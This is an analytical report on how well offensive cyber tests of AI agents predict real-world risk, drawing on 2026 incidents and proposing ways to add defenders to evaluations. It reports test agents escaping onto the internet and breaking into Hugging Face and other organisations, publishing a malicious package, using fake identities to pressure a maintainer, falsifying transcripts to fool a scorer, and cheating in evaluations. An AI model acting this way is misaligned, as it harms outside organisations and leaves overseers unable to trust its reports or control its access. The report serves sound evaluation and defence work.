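| Malicious package from an Anthropic test | Nobody | Between April and July 2026 | Unclear | An hour at most, for the package | The package site removed it |
| Australian Medicare portal | Nobody | June 2026 | OpenAI | About two months | Unclear |
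| Hugging Face | Nobody | 9 July 2026 | Hugging Face | Within about two and a half days of entry | Hugging Face cut off access, after many agents' runs had ended |
| AISI's cyber test | Nobody | 25 July 2026 | AISI | Up to three days | AISI stopped the runs |
| Indian organisations | Nobody | Unclear | AI companies | Unclear | Unclear |
| European telecom company | People | By November 2026 | Outside researchers | More than two weeks | Unclear |
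| Unnamed company (unverified) | Unclear | 2026 | The company | About four and a half hours | The attack had finished after 14 minutes |
| Perplexity | Unclear | By December 2026 | Perplexity | Unclear | Perplexity blocked it |

### Hugging Face noticed but responded late

Hugging Face runs a website where people share AI models and datasets. In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI hacking test called ExploitGym got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems, apparently looking for information that would help them pass. Three investigators from METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study risks from AI, estimated that about 700 agents took part (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*).

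The first recorded action was at 02:28 UTC on 9 July and the last at 14:14 on 13 July, according to *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, the IT company noze's summary of Hugging Face's own timeline. *How an OpenAI Agent Breached Hugging Face*, in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, reports that the agents spent about two and a half days of that period inside Hugging Face's network.

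Hugging Face's monitoring system uses a language model to separate real security signals from daily noise, and the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that links between several of these signals revealed the attack. But the system didn't mark the alert as critical, and nobody paged the on-call team immediately. The intrusion ran over a weekend, and Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes "any day of the week".

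According to noze's less favourable summary, the separate signals were never combined into one picture during the attack. Hugging Face's own statement better fits the account in which software recognised a wider attack and the delay came afterwards. In either case, the logs and alerts existed but did not get a person to act in time.

Hugging Face noticed much sooner than the typical victim in Mandiant's cases, but not soon enough to stop the agents from gaining administrator control over several groups of servers. They gained that control late on Saturday 11 July, within about a day of getting in. By midnight they had carried out more than 70% of the campaign's roughly 17,600 actions.

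Hugging Face shut down the vulnerable service and cut off the agents' access, but the attack was already slowing. The number of actions fell from 7,677 on 11 July to 3,892 the next day and 1,130 on the last day. Wijk and colleagues found that many of the agents' runs had stopped early on 12 July, for reasons they could not establish. Some of the decline therefore probably came from OpenAI's test runs ending rather than from Hugging Face's response, and a criminal's agents might not have slowed down.

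Hardening and blocking limited the damage where detection came too late. The agents twice failed to enter the main production database because it accepted connections only from approved network addresses, and other controls stopped them from using the company's automated build system to get more credentials. The only customer content they reached was a set of answers to cybersecurity challenges, stored in five datasets.

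Cleaning up afterwards was hard too. A simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the secrets the agents had collected, so a team that stopped there could have left most of the stolen credentials in use. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Hugging Face first tried to use Anthropic's models to help analyse the attack, but their safety guardrails blocked much of the work. The team switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese model it could run on its own computers, and did in hours what it says would usually take days.

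### OpenAI had earlier warnings

OpenAI was running the agents and could have stopped them at the source. Its monitoring raised the first of three main alerts almost two weeks before they broke into Hugging Face. This is the sequence in OpenAI's technical report on the incident:

- **26 May:** Around this date, an internal team observed an agent exchanging messages with other agents and saw cases of internet access that OpenAI had not allowed.
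- **27 June:** A monitoring tool raised an alert about scanning inside the research network. Responders traced it to ExploitGym, but on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop.
- **5 July:** A second alert followed an outage. Responders found that agents had taken administrator control of an internal software service. They took it offline and added restrictions, and cyber tests resumed on 7 July.
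- **8 July:** Agents reached the internet again.
- **16 July:** Hugging Face announced that an AI agent had attacked it. The next day OpenAI got in touch, as a customer that wanted to know whether its own data was affected.
- **19 July:** A third alert flagged unusual activity inside OpenAI's research systems.
- **20 July:** OpenAI connected its agents to the Hugging Face attack and began containing them.

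Staff knew what had caused the June alert and let the test continue, so the failure was more one of judgement than of monitoring. Suspicious activity is easy to excuse when the agents are supposed to be practising hacking, and a company that regularly hires people to test its security could make the same mistake.

OpenAI responded in July but treated the problem as a weakness in one piece of software. It closed the routes it had found, and agents then found another. According to the company, the leaders responsible for incident response didn't yet understand that the agents were communicating with one another or why that mattered. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure to act on several signs that the models were breaking out of their test environments.

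Luck seems to have played a part in the final discovery. The alert on 19 July came six days after the attack on Hugging Face ended, and concerned new activity against OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI then found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and contacted the company, which had already replaced two of those credentials during its own investigation. If the agents had done nothing unusual after 13 July, OpenAI might have taken much longer to realise that they were responsible.

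The agents also got into accounts on other services. Forlini reports a total of four accounts on four public services. OpenAI said it would notify the owners directly, so presumably at least some of them hadn't noticed.

### AISI stopped its agents within an hour

AISI had its own incident later in July. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a cyber test in which the agents had internet access. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code accepted into a public software project and used fake identities to pressure the project's maintainer.

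On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The team running the test began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes. Within an hour of the alert, AISI had ended all runs and isolated the relevant machines.

The response was impressive, but the behaviour had started on 25 July, up to three days before the alert. AISI was relying on general security monitoring and had no live monitoring of the test itself. An unusual data transfer triggered the alert, not the fake identities or the malicious code, so a similar agent that sent its data in a more ordinary way might have gone unnoticed for longer.

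AISI could also end the attack completely, because the agents were running on its own machines. A company under attack can usually only shut the intruder out of its network and hope they don't return.

The targets in this case responded well without a security team. A maintainer refused the malicious code, and a member of the public who was suspicious of it opened it only in an isolated environment. AISI found no resulting harm, but said that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

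### Organisations that heard it from an AI company

In October 2026, India's cybersecurity agency, CERT-In, announced that AI models under test had broken into Indian organisations and read confidential records. None of the organisations had noticed, and in every case an AI company reported the break-in, according to Khaleej Times' *Rogue AI agents broke into Indian firms' live systems, government says* (2026). CERT-In did not name the AI companies or the organisations.

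The companies found these cases through internal reviews, according to *The AI Agent That Reads Your Data May Belong To Someone Else*, an opinion article in Eurasia Review. The weaknesses included exposed credentials and overly broad cloud permissions. An agent that logs in with valid credentials and only reads files can look a lot like an employee at work, so even a competent team might have struggled to tell these intrusions from ordinary activity.

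In a similar case in Australia, an OpenAI agent accessed a portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, in June 2026. OpenAI learned of the access in August and reported it to the government in September. A provider's discovery doesn't help the victim until the provider reports it. OpenAI has since apologised for the hack, Khaleej Times reports.

Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 that its models had breached three organisations during tests dating back to April. In one of those tests, Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, a public site for sharing Python software. The package ran on 15 real systems in the hour or so before PyPI removed it, according to SC Media's *AI agents breach production systems, spread malware in major exploits*.

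One of those 15 systems was a security scanner, which installed the package and exposed credentials. The agent then used them to get into a security company's infrastructure. As in *Synthetic APTs*, the attacker benefited from a security tool. An hour is a fast response by most standards, but removing the package didn't cancel the credentials already exposed.

### Intrusions directed by people

The test incidents are an imperfect guide to how visible criminal attacks would be. Agents in tests are usually working to finish a task, while a person who directs an agent may want money or secrets, and can choose targets and tell the agent to stay hidden.

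The best-known early case of a directed attack is an espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in November 2025. A group that Anthropic linked to the Chinese state had used Claude against about thirty organisations and got into a small number of them. Anthropic noticed suspicious activity in September and spent the next ten days investigating, banning accounts and notifying victims. It could connect attacks on many organisations because it could see how the attackers used Claude, whereas each target could see only the attack on itself.

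An outside security firm, Malbear Labs, discovered an AI agent's attack on a European telecom company because the attacker had left a folder of records exposed on the internet, Infosecurity Magazine's *Jailbroken AI Agent Ran Two-Week Attack on European Telecom* reports. The agent ran on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and a person directed it, mostly with brief messages such as "Go on". It attacked the company and 13 organisations hosted on its systems for more than two weeks.

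The telecom company had some endpoint protection, which blocked the agent at least once. The agent then changed its approach without help from the person directing it. Agents in *CyberPersistBench* often got stuck when they were blocked, but one campaign isn't enough to show that agents in general have improved since then. Much of the evidence for what the agent took comes from its own reports, so the damage is less certain than the length of the attack.

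Many attacks end too quickly for a response within two days, or even two hours, to help. The FBI warned in November 2026 about an AI hacking tool called ARTEX, which criminals had been using since at least August. In some cases, attackers gained privileged access less than three hours after choosing a target, according to IBTimes UK's *CIA Hack Linked to AI Tool the FBI Warned About*. CERT-In found that directed attacks in India took a few hours, down from days. Victims that didn't clean up completely were attacked again within days.

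The most extreme account comes from David Kennedy, a security specialist who said on CNN that he was responding to a breach at an unnamed company. He said that AI agents had stolen data and encrypted the company's files within 14 minutes, and that the company noticed about four and a half hours later because of an outage. Bureau of AI's *AI agent swarm reportedly bypassed MFA, stole data* notes that nobody has independently verified his account. If the times are right, noticing ten times sooner, after 27 minutes, would still have been too late, and only automatic blocking or a very fast automated response could have stopped the attack.

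Some defences stop AI attackers. In September 2026, the security company GreyNoise reported an AI-run campaign that compromised 395 organisations in 48 countries through weaknesses in print-management software. At one American high school, the attacker gained administrator control of the network seven minutes after getting in. Eurasia Review reports that the attacker did not gain that much control at most of the identified victims, and that a firewall blocked an attempt elsewhere.

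The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Hacker Targets Perplexity, Reportedly Breaches Two Other Companies* (2026) reports that Perplexity, which makes an AI search engine, blocked an agent that was looking for its cloud credentials, and that related attacks obtained cloud credentials at two other companies. Perplexity's response is one of the few published examples of a target stopping an AI agent. The case suggests that the same campaign can fail at one company and succeed at another.

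### When the provider can't see the attack

If an attacker uses a model through a provider's online service, the provider can look for signs of hacking in the attacker's requests and the model's actions. This can work even if the target has poor security. For example, if a provider notices and stops 60% of attacks and the targets independently stop 30%, 28% of attacks get past both.

Anyone can download an open-weight model, and an attacker who runs one on their own computers has no provider watching. In the example, 70% of attacks would then succeed, two and a half times as many as with a provider watching, even though the model's ability and the targets' defences are the same.

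These percentages are only illustrative. Nobody has published a reliable estimate of how many attacks providers catch, and providers' record during tests is mixed. OpenAI connected the Hugging Face campaign to its own agents 11 days after the campaign's first action, and took about two months to learn of the access to the Medicare portal.

Providers may be better at noticing attacks that involve their public products, because OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards for the tests. OpenAI says its production guardrails would have recognised the Hugging Face attack as unsafe. That is plausible, but it is the company's own judgement after the event, and someone would still have had to decide whether to stop the attack.

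Providers also can't be certain that their records of an agent's actions are accurate. Agents in the Hugging Face attack looked for ways to falsify their own transcripts because they wrongly believed an automated scorer would check them. Wijk and colleagues found successful falsification in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, though always on a small scale. The agents were trying to fool the scorer, not OpenAI's security staff, but a provider relying on the same transcripts could also miss something.

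The victim may not know whether there is a provider to contact. When Hugging Face announced the attack, it could not tell whether the agents were using a commercial service or an open-weight model. The attacker in the telecom campaign used a model from a company that releases open-weight models, and the campaign was discovered through exposed files.

### The cases missing from the record

Intrusions that nobody notices don't appear in any list of incidents, which makes victims look more alert than they are. Suppose AI agents carry out 1,000 intrusions, victims notice 20% of them, and providers notice 30%. If detections by the two are independent, victims or providers notice 440 intrusions in total. Victims noticed 200 of those, so their detection rate appears to be 45% rather than 20%.

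If all the attackers switched to open-weight models on their own computers, only the 200 intrusions that victims noticed would be on record. The other 800 would go undiscovered, so victims would appear to notice every attack.

Cases that providers find in their own logs are a better guide to how often victims notice. In the example, providers find 300 intrusions, and victims noticed 60 of them, which gives the correct rate of 20%. CERT-In's cases are of this kind, and none of the victims had noticed. How much this shows about the true detection rate depends on the number of organisations. If there were five, a true rate of 45% would produce no detections about 5% of the time. If there were twenty, a true rate of about 14% would give the same 5% chance.

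The independence assumption may also be wrong. Noisy attacks are easier for both victims and providers to notice, so the attacks that providers find are probably noisier than average. That would make the victims' failure to notice any of them even more worrying. But AI companies may have had more reason to report cases to CERT-In when the victims didn't already know about them.

Failed attacks are missing because a company that blocks an agent has little reason to announce it, and may not know that the attacker was an AI system. GreyNoise counted 395 compromised organisations, but that figure doesn't show how many the attackers tried. Their success rate would be 79% if they tried 500 organisations and less than 1% if they tried 50,000.

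The known victims aren't typical either. The victims of the print-software campaign all used the same product, and agents attacked Hugging Face to try to pass a test. Ransomware victims usually find out eventually because their systems stop working, but victims of espionage may never find out. Even organisations that run AI tests may not know about all of their incidents, and AISI is now checking its past evaluations for similar behaviour that it missed.

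## Does leaving out defenders overstate or understate the risk?

On its own, leaving out defenders makes an attack look easier than it would be. But the tests also leave out things that would help an attacker, such as employees to deceive and forgotten old servers. A score from a test without defenders probably overstates the attacker's chances against a fast, capable security team, but it may well understate them where nobody reads the alerts, especially if the score is low.

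### Errors in both directions

The table lists the main ways an offence-only test can mislead people about risk. The ratings show how good the evidence is that each error matters, not how large the error is.

| Feature of the test | Effect on the estimate | Evidence | Main reason for the rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody responds to the attack | Overstates | Strong | Attackers usually achieved less against AI defenders, and sometimes nothing |
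| Alerts cost the agent nothing | Overstates | Moderate | Agents set off decoys and alerts that a real team might act on |
| Designers planted the weaknesses | Overstates | Moderate | A complete route to the goal is certain to exist |
| The agent starts inside the network | Overstates | Moderate | Getting in seems to be hard for many agents |
| The model's safeguards are off | Overstates, for users of the public version | Moderate | Public versions refuse some requests |
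| The agent can cheat | Overstates | Weak | Models try shortcuts, but the effect on range scores is unclear |
| The budget and tools are limited | Understates | Strong | Scores keep rising with larger budgets |
| No human helps the agent | Understates | Weak | AISI thinks a person could help but has not measured how much |
| There are no employees to deceive | Understates | Moderate | Phishing is a common way into large organisations |
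| There are no cloud services or neglected systems | Probably understates | Moderate | AISI's own cloud platform had a serious weakness that nobody knew about |
| There is little security software to attack | Understates | Weak | Attackers took over defenders' tools, but mostly on one range |
| Only one narrow goal counts | Understates | Weak | A criminal might settle for less |

Some of the errors overlap, so counting the rows wouldn't show whether leaving out defenders overstates or understates the risk. Noise hurts an attacker only if somebody responds to it, so leaving out the response and leaving out the penalty for alerts are largely the same error. A test that starts inside the network also gives the attacker the access a deceived employee would normally provide, so leaving out employees matters only for later steps, such as persuading the IT helpdesk to reset a password.

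Planted weaknesses help an agent because they are placed to form a working attack. AISI describes its ranges as hosts, services and vulnerabilities that experts have arranged into sequential attack chains. An agent that keeps searching such a range will eventually find a weakness that leads to the next step, whereas most discoveries in a real network are dead ends. Irregular reports that on *FrontierCyber*, which uses real products, GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones, 39% of the hard ones and none of the elite ones. The same model averaged 100% on Irregular's short simulated network attacks. This gap is consistent with planted weaknesses making tests easier, but the tasks differ too much for it to show by how much.

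The evidence about cheating is harder to interpret. AISI found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, all five models in the study used shortcuts, workarounds or prohibited actions instead of following the intended path. If a shortcut exists only because of how the test was built, a success that depends on it overstates the model's ability. But a real attacker doesn't have to follow the intended path, and some shortcuts may show resourcefulness that would also work against a company.

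The tests also leave out things that would help an attacker, most of which relate to how companies are actually broken into. ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’* cites the NCSC's annual review, which runs to August 2026 and found that 88% of incidents at large organisations began with an attack on a public-facing application, phishing, misuse of a valid account, or an attack on a remote-access service. The models on Zero Energy had nobody to phish and no valid account to misuse.

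Cloud services could help or hinder an attacker, since the provider manages part of the security. But the weakness that models found on AISI's own research platform, in a project that used less than £1,000 of tokens, suggests that they often help. AISI has full-time security staff, so an ordinary company's cloud setup may well be worse. Neglected systems more clearly help the attacker. Help Net Security reports that the NCSC's Peter Haigh advises organisations to replace or disconnect internet-facing systems that they can't scan, patch or monitor, and until then to assume that an attacker may already control them.

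Security software can also give an attacker a way in. The attacker in *Synthetic APTs* often took over the defender's own management software, and a security scanner exposed credentials in one of Anthropic's 2026 incidents. A range without such software lacks these openings. They probably matter less than the protection the software gives, but they mean adding a defence won't necessarily make an attack harder.

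Finally, Zero Energy counted only the recovery of an administrator's password hash as success. The intruder in the bakery example needed far less control, just a login that could open the recipe folder.

### Is an offence-only score an upper bound?

An offence-only score may not be an upper bound on real-world success, even though we would expect defenders to lower the success rate. A model that finishes 30% of its runs in a test without defenders could finish more than 30% in the real world, where defenders are present.

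There is a good argument behind this. Take whatever sequence of actions gives an attacker the best chance against a defended network. If the defenders went home, the same actions would work at least as often, since all the defenders did was get in the way. So if $U$ is the chance of success for the best attack on the undefended network, and $D$ is the chance for the best attack on the defended one,

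$$D \le U$$

The argument holds only if the attacker is the same in both cases and the test drew out its full ability, because $U$ refers to the best attack, not the one the agent tried. The two networks must also be identical except for the defences, and the defences must only hinder the attacker. A published score on a simulated range meets none of these conditions exactly.

The condition about identical networks is probably the one that fails most often, and a small example shows how. Suppose a range has one route to the goal, and the agent completes it 40% of the time. A real company has an equally difficult route, but also a forgotten server and an employee who is careless with her password. Each gives the agent another independent 40% chance. With nobody watching, the agent gets in with probability

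$$1-(1-0.4)^3 = 78\%$$

Now the company adds defenders who cut the agent's chance of success on each route from 40% to 20%. The agent still gets in 49% of the time, more than the 40% it scored on a range with no defenders.

The result changes if catching the agent once ends the attack. If the defenders stop half of all attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, the agent gets in 39% of the time, just under its score. So whether the score is an upper bound may depend on whether the defenders remove the intruder or only block one route and let the intruder try another.

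More generally, suppose a company has $k$ independent routes, each with the success rate $s$ from the test. The score is an upper bound only if the defenders stop at least this share of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded:

$$1-\frac{s}{1-(1-s)^k}$$

With three routes and a score of 40%, the share of attacks that defenders must stop is 49%. It falls to 10% with a score of 90% and rises to 65% with a score of 5%, so low scores are the least safe to use as upper bounds. If the agent scores zero on the range's only route but could succeed on one of the others, defenders would have to stop every attack.

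At the other extreme, a score of 100% is always an upper bound, but it tells us nothing because no success rate can be higher. The two Astra models' perfect scores on Zero Energy therefore put no limit on what they could do to a real company. GPT-5.6 Sol's score of zero may not put a strict limit on that model either. Haigh thinks the simulated network may be more secure than many live ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine. A model that fails on Zero Energy could still break into an ordinary company with a forgotten server.

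Even a valid upper bound would apply to one attempt on one company, and a criminal can try fifty.

### Could a real attacker get more out of the model?

Elicitation shortfall is the gap between what a model does in a test and what it could do with the best tools, instructions, budget and human help. The clearest evidence of it comes from token budgets. Help Net Security reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy used 73.1 million tokens, while AISI has capped some of its shorter tasks at 2.5 million. Under that cap, the median run would have ended after about 3% of its tokens, or roughly half an hour into a 15-hour attack if the model used them at a steady pace. Even the fastest run, which cost about $50, would have used about 20 million tokens at the same price per token. With the cap in place, a model that solved the range every time would almost certainly have scored zero.

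Agents on the ranges get far more tokens than that, but even there AISI expected Mythos Preview to improve with a higher limit. Token limits can distort trends as well as scores. In later work, AISI found that raising them changed how difficult a task agents could solve and how fast frontier models appeared to improve. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months, assuming a limit of 2.5 million tokens.

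There is much less evidence on human help, and AISI didn't measure how much it would have improved the Zero Energy results. The person directing the attack on the European telecom company gave the agent little guidance, which suggests that some criminals contribute little to their agents' attacks. A skilled intruder who recognises when the agent is stuck might help a great deal. One agent's score may also be a poor guide to what hundreds can do when they work together, as about 700 did against Hugging Face.

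For reasons like these, AISI says its Zero Energy findings "should be read as a floor, not a ceiling", according to CNA's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test*. AISI also took the models' original research during the attack as a sign that they could do more than it had seen.

AISI's "floor" refers to the models' capability, not their success against real companies. A model can be more capable than its score suggests and still fail against a security team, so AISI's statement is compatible with the view that offence-only tests overstate risk. "Floor" also slightly overstates what the test shows about capability, because the router error made the test easier than AISI intended. The models' success rate could fall below 100% when AISI corrects the error and starts them outside the network.

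Booz Allen Hamilton, an American defence and technology contractor, argues more strongly in *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) that evaluating models in isolation "materially understates the risk". It says this is because attackers use a whole system, made up of the model, its tools, its freedom to act, and a harness (the software that connects the model to tools and memory).

Booz Allen tested 18 American and Chinese models on what it calls a production-grade company network. It scored them, with and without login credentials, on how far they got through seven stages, from scanning the target to controlling the Windows domain. All but one got into the network. Four reached full control of the domain, four more got as far as moving between machines, and two got as far as stealing credentials. Booz Allen judged only one able to carry out a whole attack on its own. A later addendum covers newer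 models and revises some of the rankings, so these results will date quickly.

Of the 18 models, 17 got in, which suggests that starting inside a network isn't always a large advantage. This evidence is weaker if the way in was easy, and "production-grade" is the company's own description.

Booz Allen scored the models using the network's logs, including those of an intrusion detection system, rather than the models' claims. That is a good way to establish what a model did, but recording an alert isn't the same as responding to it. The claim that tests understate risk is about elicitation, and even if it is right, we still wouldn't know how any of the 18 models would fare against a defender.

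Booz Allen also has a commercial interest in the conclusion. It urges the United States to speed up its use of AI for both cyberattack and defence, and as a contractor it could expect to be paid for such work. The argument about harnesses is still plausible, since AISI also expects better tools to raise its scores.

Evaluators can also get more out of a model than a typical criminal would. AISI has specialists and tested the Astra models with their safeguards off, while a criminal using the public version has to get past those safeguards. This advantage may not last. According to Help Net Security, Haigh expects open-weight models to match Astra's hacking ability during 2027, because AISI has found that they trail the best closed models by four to six months. GPT-6 Astra was released in September 2026, so that gap would put the match between January and March. But this depends on the gap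 staying the same, and AISI had warned earlier in the year that its measurements didn't predict whether open models would repeat the jump made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

### Which defender?

Whether a model would succeed against a defended company depends on the company, because "defended" describes both a company with one overworked IT manager and a bank with analysts on duty all night.

In the NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), Haigh sees no proof in the Zero Energy results that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. But he thinks it "perhaps likely" that the newest models could compromise some share of UK company networks, given the security practices the NCSC commonly encounters. These judgements are compatible because his caution is about the best-defended organisations.

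Both halves of this seem right, but the warning is weaker than it may sound. "Some share" would be true whether the models could break into one network in a thousand or half of them. The warning also rests partly on the NCSC's experience of what companies are like, not just on the test. That experience may be unrepresentative, since an agency that helps the victims of attacks will see a lot of badly defended networks.

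A sceptic would say that success in a laboratory is weak evidence of success against defended firms. After the April results, The Record pointed out that AISI's test networks were deliberately simplified and undefended, which tempered some of the more dramatic interpretations. That was a strong objection to The Last Ones, but it is weaker for Zero Energy, which was better secured, though it had no security team either.

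Even tests on live networks may not show how an agent performs against defenders who try to stop it. A commentary published by RUSI, a British defence think tank, cites a Stanford study in which an agent outperformed most human professionals in live company environments. The study appears to be the ARTEMIS trial, in which the university's staff let the agent continue.

However, leaving out defenders overstates the risk only for firms that would notice the attack and stop it in time. The Hugging Face intrusion showed that a firm whose monitoring detects an attack can still do badly if nobody acts on a Saturday night.

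To get from a test score to an overall risk, one would need to know how defences vary across the organisations that attackers choose. If a share $w_i$ of attacks hits organisations of type $i$, each attack succeeds with probability $p_i$, and a success does harm $h_i$, the average harm per attack is

$$\sum_i w_i\,p_i\,h_i$$

Suppose an agent attacks 100 companies of three types. All the numbers are invented.

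| Type of company | Companies | Chance of success | Expected break-ins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capable team at all hours | 10 | 2% | 0.2 |
| Good software, nobody on duty at night | 40 | 40% | 16 |
| Alerts that nobody reads | 50 | 80% | 40 |

The agent breaks into about 56 companies. A test with an excellent defender would give a success rate of 2%, and an offence-only test might give 80%. Each rate is accurate for one type of company, but neither is close to the average across companies.

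The average may also be the wrong measure. If the ten best-defended companies are banks and power suppliers, where a break-in does 100 times as much harm as elsewhere, they account for about a quarter of the expected harm despite suffering almost none of the break-ins. The offence-only result is then most useful for assessing ransomware at small firms, but anyone worried about the power grid needs to know whether the 2% figure is right or should be 10%.

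The available evidence on real organisations suggests that many are poorly defended. In its assessment of the AI threat up to 2027, the NCSC said there would almost certainly be a "digital divide" between systems that keep pace with the threat and a large proportion that are more vulnerable. A UK government letter to business leaders says that most successful attacks exploit simple weaknesses such as outdated software and weak passwords. NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) says that "tech on the cheap" has left British organisations exposed.

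None of this shows what share of organisations would notice an intruder. The letter describes successful attacks, which disproportionately hit badly defended organisations. ITPro reports that the NCSC's Early Warning service told 8,500 organisations in a year that someone might have compromised their systems, while the agency received 1,831 reports of attacks. Many of the 8,500 presumably hadn't noticed anything, but some warnings may have been false alarms, and organisations that had noticed an intruder didn't need to wait for a warning.

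Survey figures on continuous monitoring would help, but they would depend heavily on how the question was worded. A company can truthfully say that it monitors its network all the time if its software never stops recording. It would be better to ask how soon someone with the authority to disconnect a server would see a serious alert raised at 3 a.m. on a Sunday. Even at Hugging Face, that would have taken uncomfortably long in July 2026.

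Cost is one reason to expect many organisations to respond poorly to attacks. ITPro's *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense* reports that Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, calls setting up a security operations centre (SOC) a lengthy and often expensive process. A company has to settle legal questions and policies, then export data from its live systems to a new platform, before anyone can investigate an alert.

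AI defenders could eventually make good monitoring much cheaper, but Chismon thinks autonomous defence might struggle to keep up with AI attackers, mainly because of organisational politics. An attacker can run an agent and see what breaks, while a company has to be sure its own agent won't take down the payroll system. If he is right, offence-only tests could become a better guide to what happens at ordinary companies over the next few years, though they would remain a poor guide to the best-defended ones.

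## How can a test include detection and response?

Banks, armed forces and security companies tested their defenders against human attackers long before anyone tested AI agents. Evaluators can borrow a lot from these exercises, though probably not the practice of attacking live systems.

### Exercises with human attackers

In a red-team exercise, hired attackers try to reach an agreed target, such as a bank's payment system. Only a small control group inside the bank has approved the test, and the bank's defenders work as usual without knowing about it. The exercise therefore measures whether they notice the attack among their ordinary alerts and how quickly they act.

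In a purple-team exercise, attackers and defenders go through the attack together and check after each step what it left in the logs and whether a detection rule fired. Because the defenders know the attack is coming, the exercise shows where detection fails but not how quickly an unprepared team would have reacted. It suits AI agents well because evaluators already have a complete record of the agent's commands to compare with the defenders' logs.

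Several established schemes build on these two formats.

| Scheme | Do the defenders know? | What it measures | What suits AI agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| TIBER-EU and DORA (EU financial firms) | No | Whether a firm notices and stops an attack on its live systems | Realistic scenarios, and help for attackers who get stuck |
| CBEST (UK financial firms) | No | The same, with an assessment of the firm's detection and response | Separate findings on the attack and the defence |
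| ATT&CK Evaluations (security products) | Yes | Which steps of an imitated attack a product detects | A record of detection at each step |
| Locked Shields (national teams) | Yes | How well a team protects a network and keeps it running | The same attack on many defenders, and points for working services |

The European Central Bank published TIBER-EU, a framework for testing financial firms, in 2018. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires firms that regulators select to run similar tests, normally every three years. Specialists first study who might attack the firm and how. Testers then imitate those attackers for at least twelve weeks, and afterward review the attack with the firm's defenders.

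If the testers get stuck, the control group can give them a "leg-up", such as a working login. Evaluators could do the same for AI agents. When Mythos Preview got stuck early on Cooling Tower, a leg-up would have let AISI test the later steps. Evaluators would have to score runs with a leg-up separately from runs without one.

The Bank of England's CBEST scheme, which dates from 2014, works in much the same way. Both schemes have the drawback that one attack on one firm gives a sample of one, and testers cannot reset a live bank to repeat the attack.

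In ATT&CK Evaluations, MITRE's staff imitate a known hacking group step by step and record what each security product did, such as only logging the activity, or flagging it as suspicious and identifying the method. That distinction would be just as useful in an AI test, but the prepared script wouldn't be, because an agent chooses its own route and evaluators would have to label the steps afterwards.

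A NATO-accredited cyber defence centre in Estonia runs an annual exercise called Locked Shields. National teams defend copies of the same fictional network against the same group of attackers, and they lose points if their services stop working. AI agents suit this format better than people do, because evaluators can start twenty copies of the same attacker at once. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* cites research on using language models to automate some of the defending teams' work at Locked Shields.

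Live systems are a much worse fit for agents. According to SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right*, a commentary on this year's incidents, security teams know how to scope a human penetration test by defining the targets, listing the excluded systems and writing down when the testers must stop. But those limits only work if the test environment behaves as everyone expects. In one of Irregular's tests, the model had been wrongly told that it had no internet access. The fictional target had the same name as a real website, and the model attacked the real site.

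### Five ways to add a defender

The cheapest option is to install sensors, let the attack run to the end and work out afterwards what a defender could have done. If an agent sets off its first serious alert after 4 hours and reaches its goal after 15, a team that contains the attack within 11 hours of the alert would have stopped it. Evaluators can repeat this calculation for every run and any response time, so one set of runs covers both fast and slow teams. Ghanem pointed out that the logs also help defenders learn what an agent's activity looks like on a network.

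The calculation assumes that the agent would have behaved the same way if alerts had consequences, and that the team's response would have worked. Either assumption could be wrong, so logging gives a first estimate of how visible an attack is, not a success rate against defenders.

Evaluators can end the run when the agent sets off a serious alert. This costs almost nothing and may save money, because some runs finish early. If the agent knows the rule, it also has a reason to avoid setting off alerts. But the rule simulates a defender who reads every alert immediately and never hesitates, and hardly any company has such a defender.

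A fairer version adds chance and delay. Suppose a program gives each serious alert a 20% chance of being noticed and ends the run eight hours after the first noticed alert. An agent that sets off nine alerts would be noticed 87% of the time, though it might still finish within the eight hours. The 20% and the eight hours are guesses about a particular kind of company, so evaluators should try several values. Taking points off for each alert is simpler, but somebody then has to decide how many alerts should offset the points for stealing a database.

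Having a program respond by fixed rules is more realistic. It might disconnect any machine that contacts a honeypot, or lock an account after a series of suspicious logins. An agent that loses one machine can continue from another, so the test shows whether it recovers. Engineers have to write and check the rules once, and each run then costs very little extra. The program also responds the same way every time, which makes models easier to compare.

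A program that responds to alerts by fixed rules is a poor substitute for an analyst who investigates. A good analyst who finds one stolen password will try to find out which others the intruder has, but the program will do this only if its rules cover it. The program also acts on false alarms, so evaluators need to count the legitimate users it locks out.

Attackers can learn fixed rules too, especially if the rules are public. Models may have seen published detection rules in training, and an agent with internet access might look up details of the test. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, a team of attacking agents appeared to capture 19 of the 27 flags in a commercial practice network, but the researchers found that the agents had retrieved published solutions and could verify only 14 of the captures. Evaluators could keep some detection rules private and check whether an agent triggers them more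 often than the public ones. A large gap would mean that the score is a poor guide to how the agent would do against companies that write their own rules, though knowing the public rules isn't cheating, since real attackers can read them as well.

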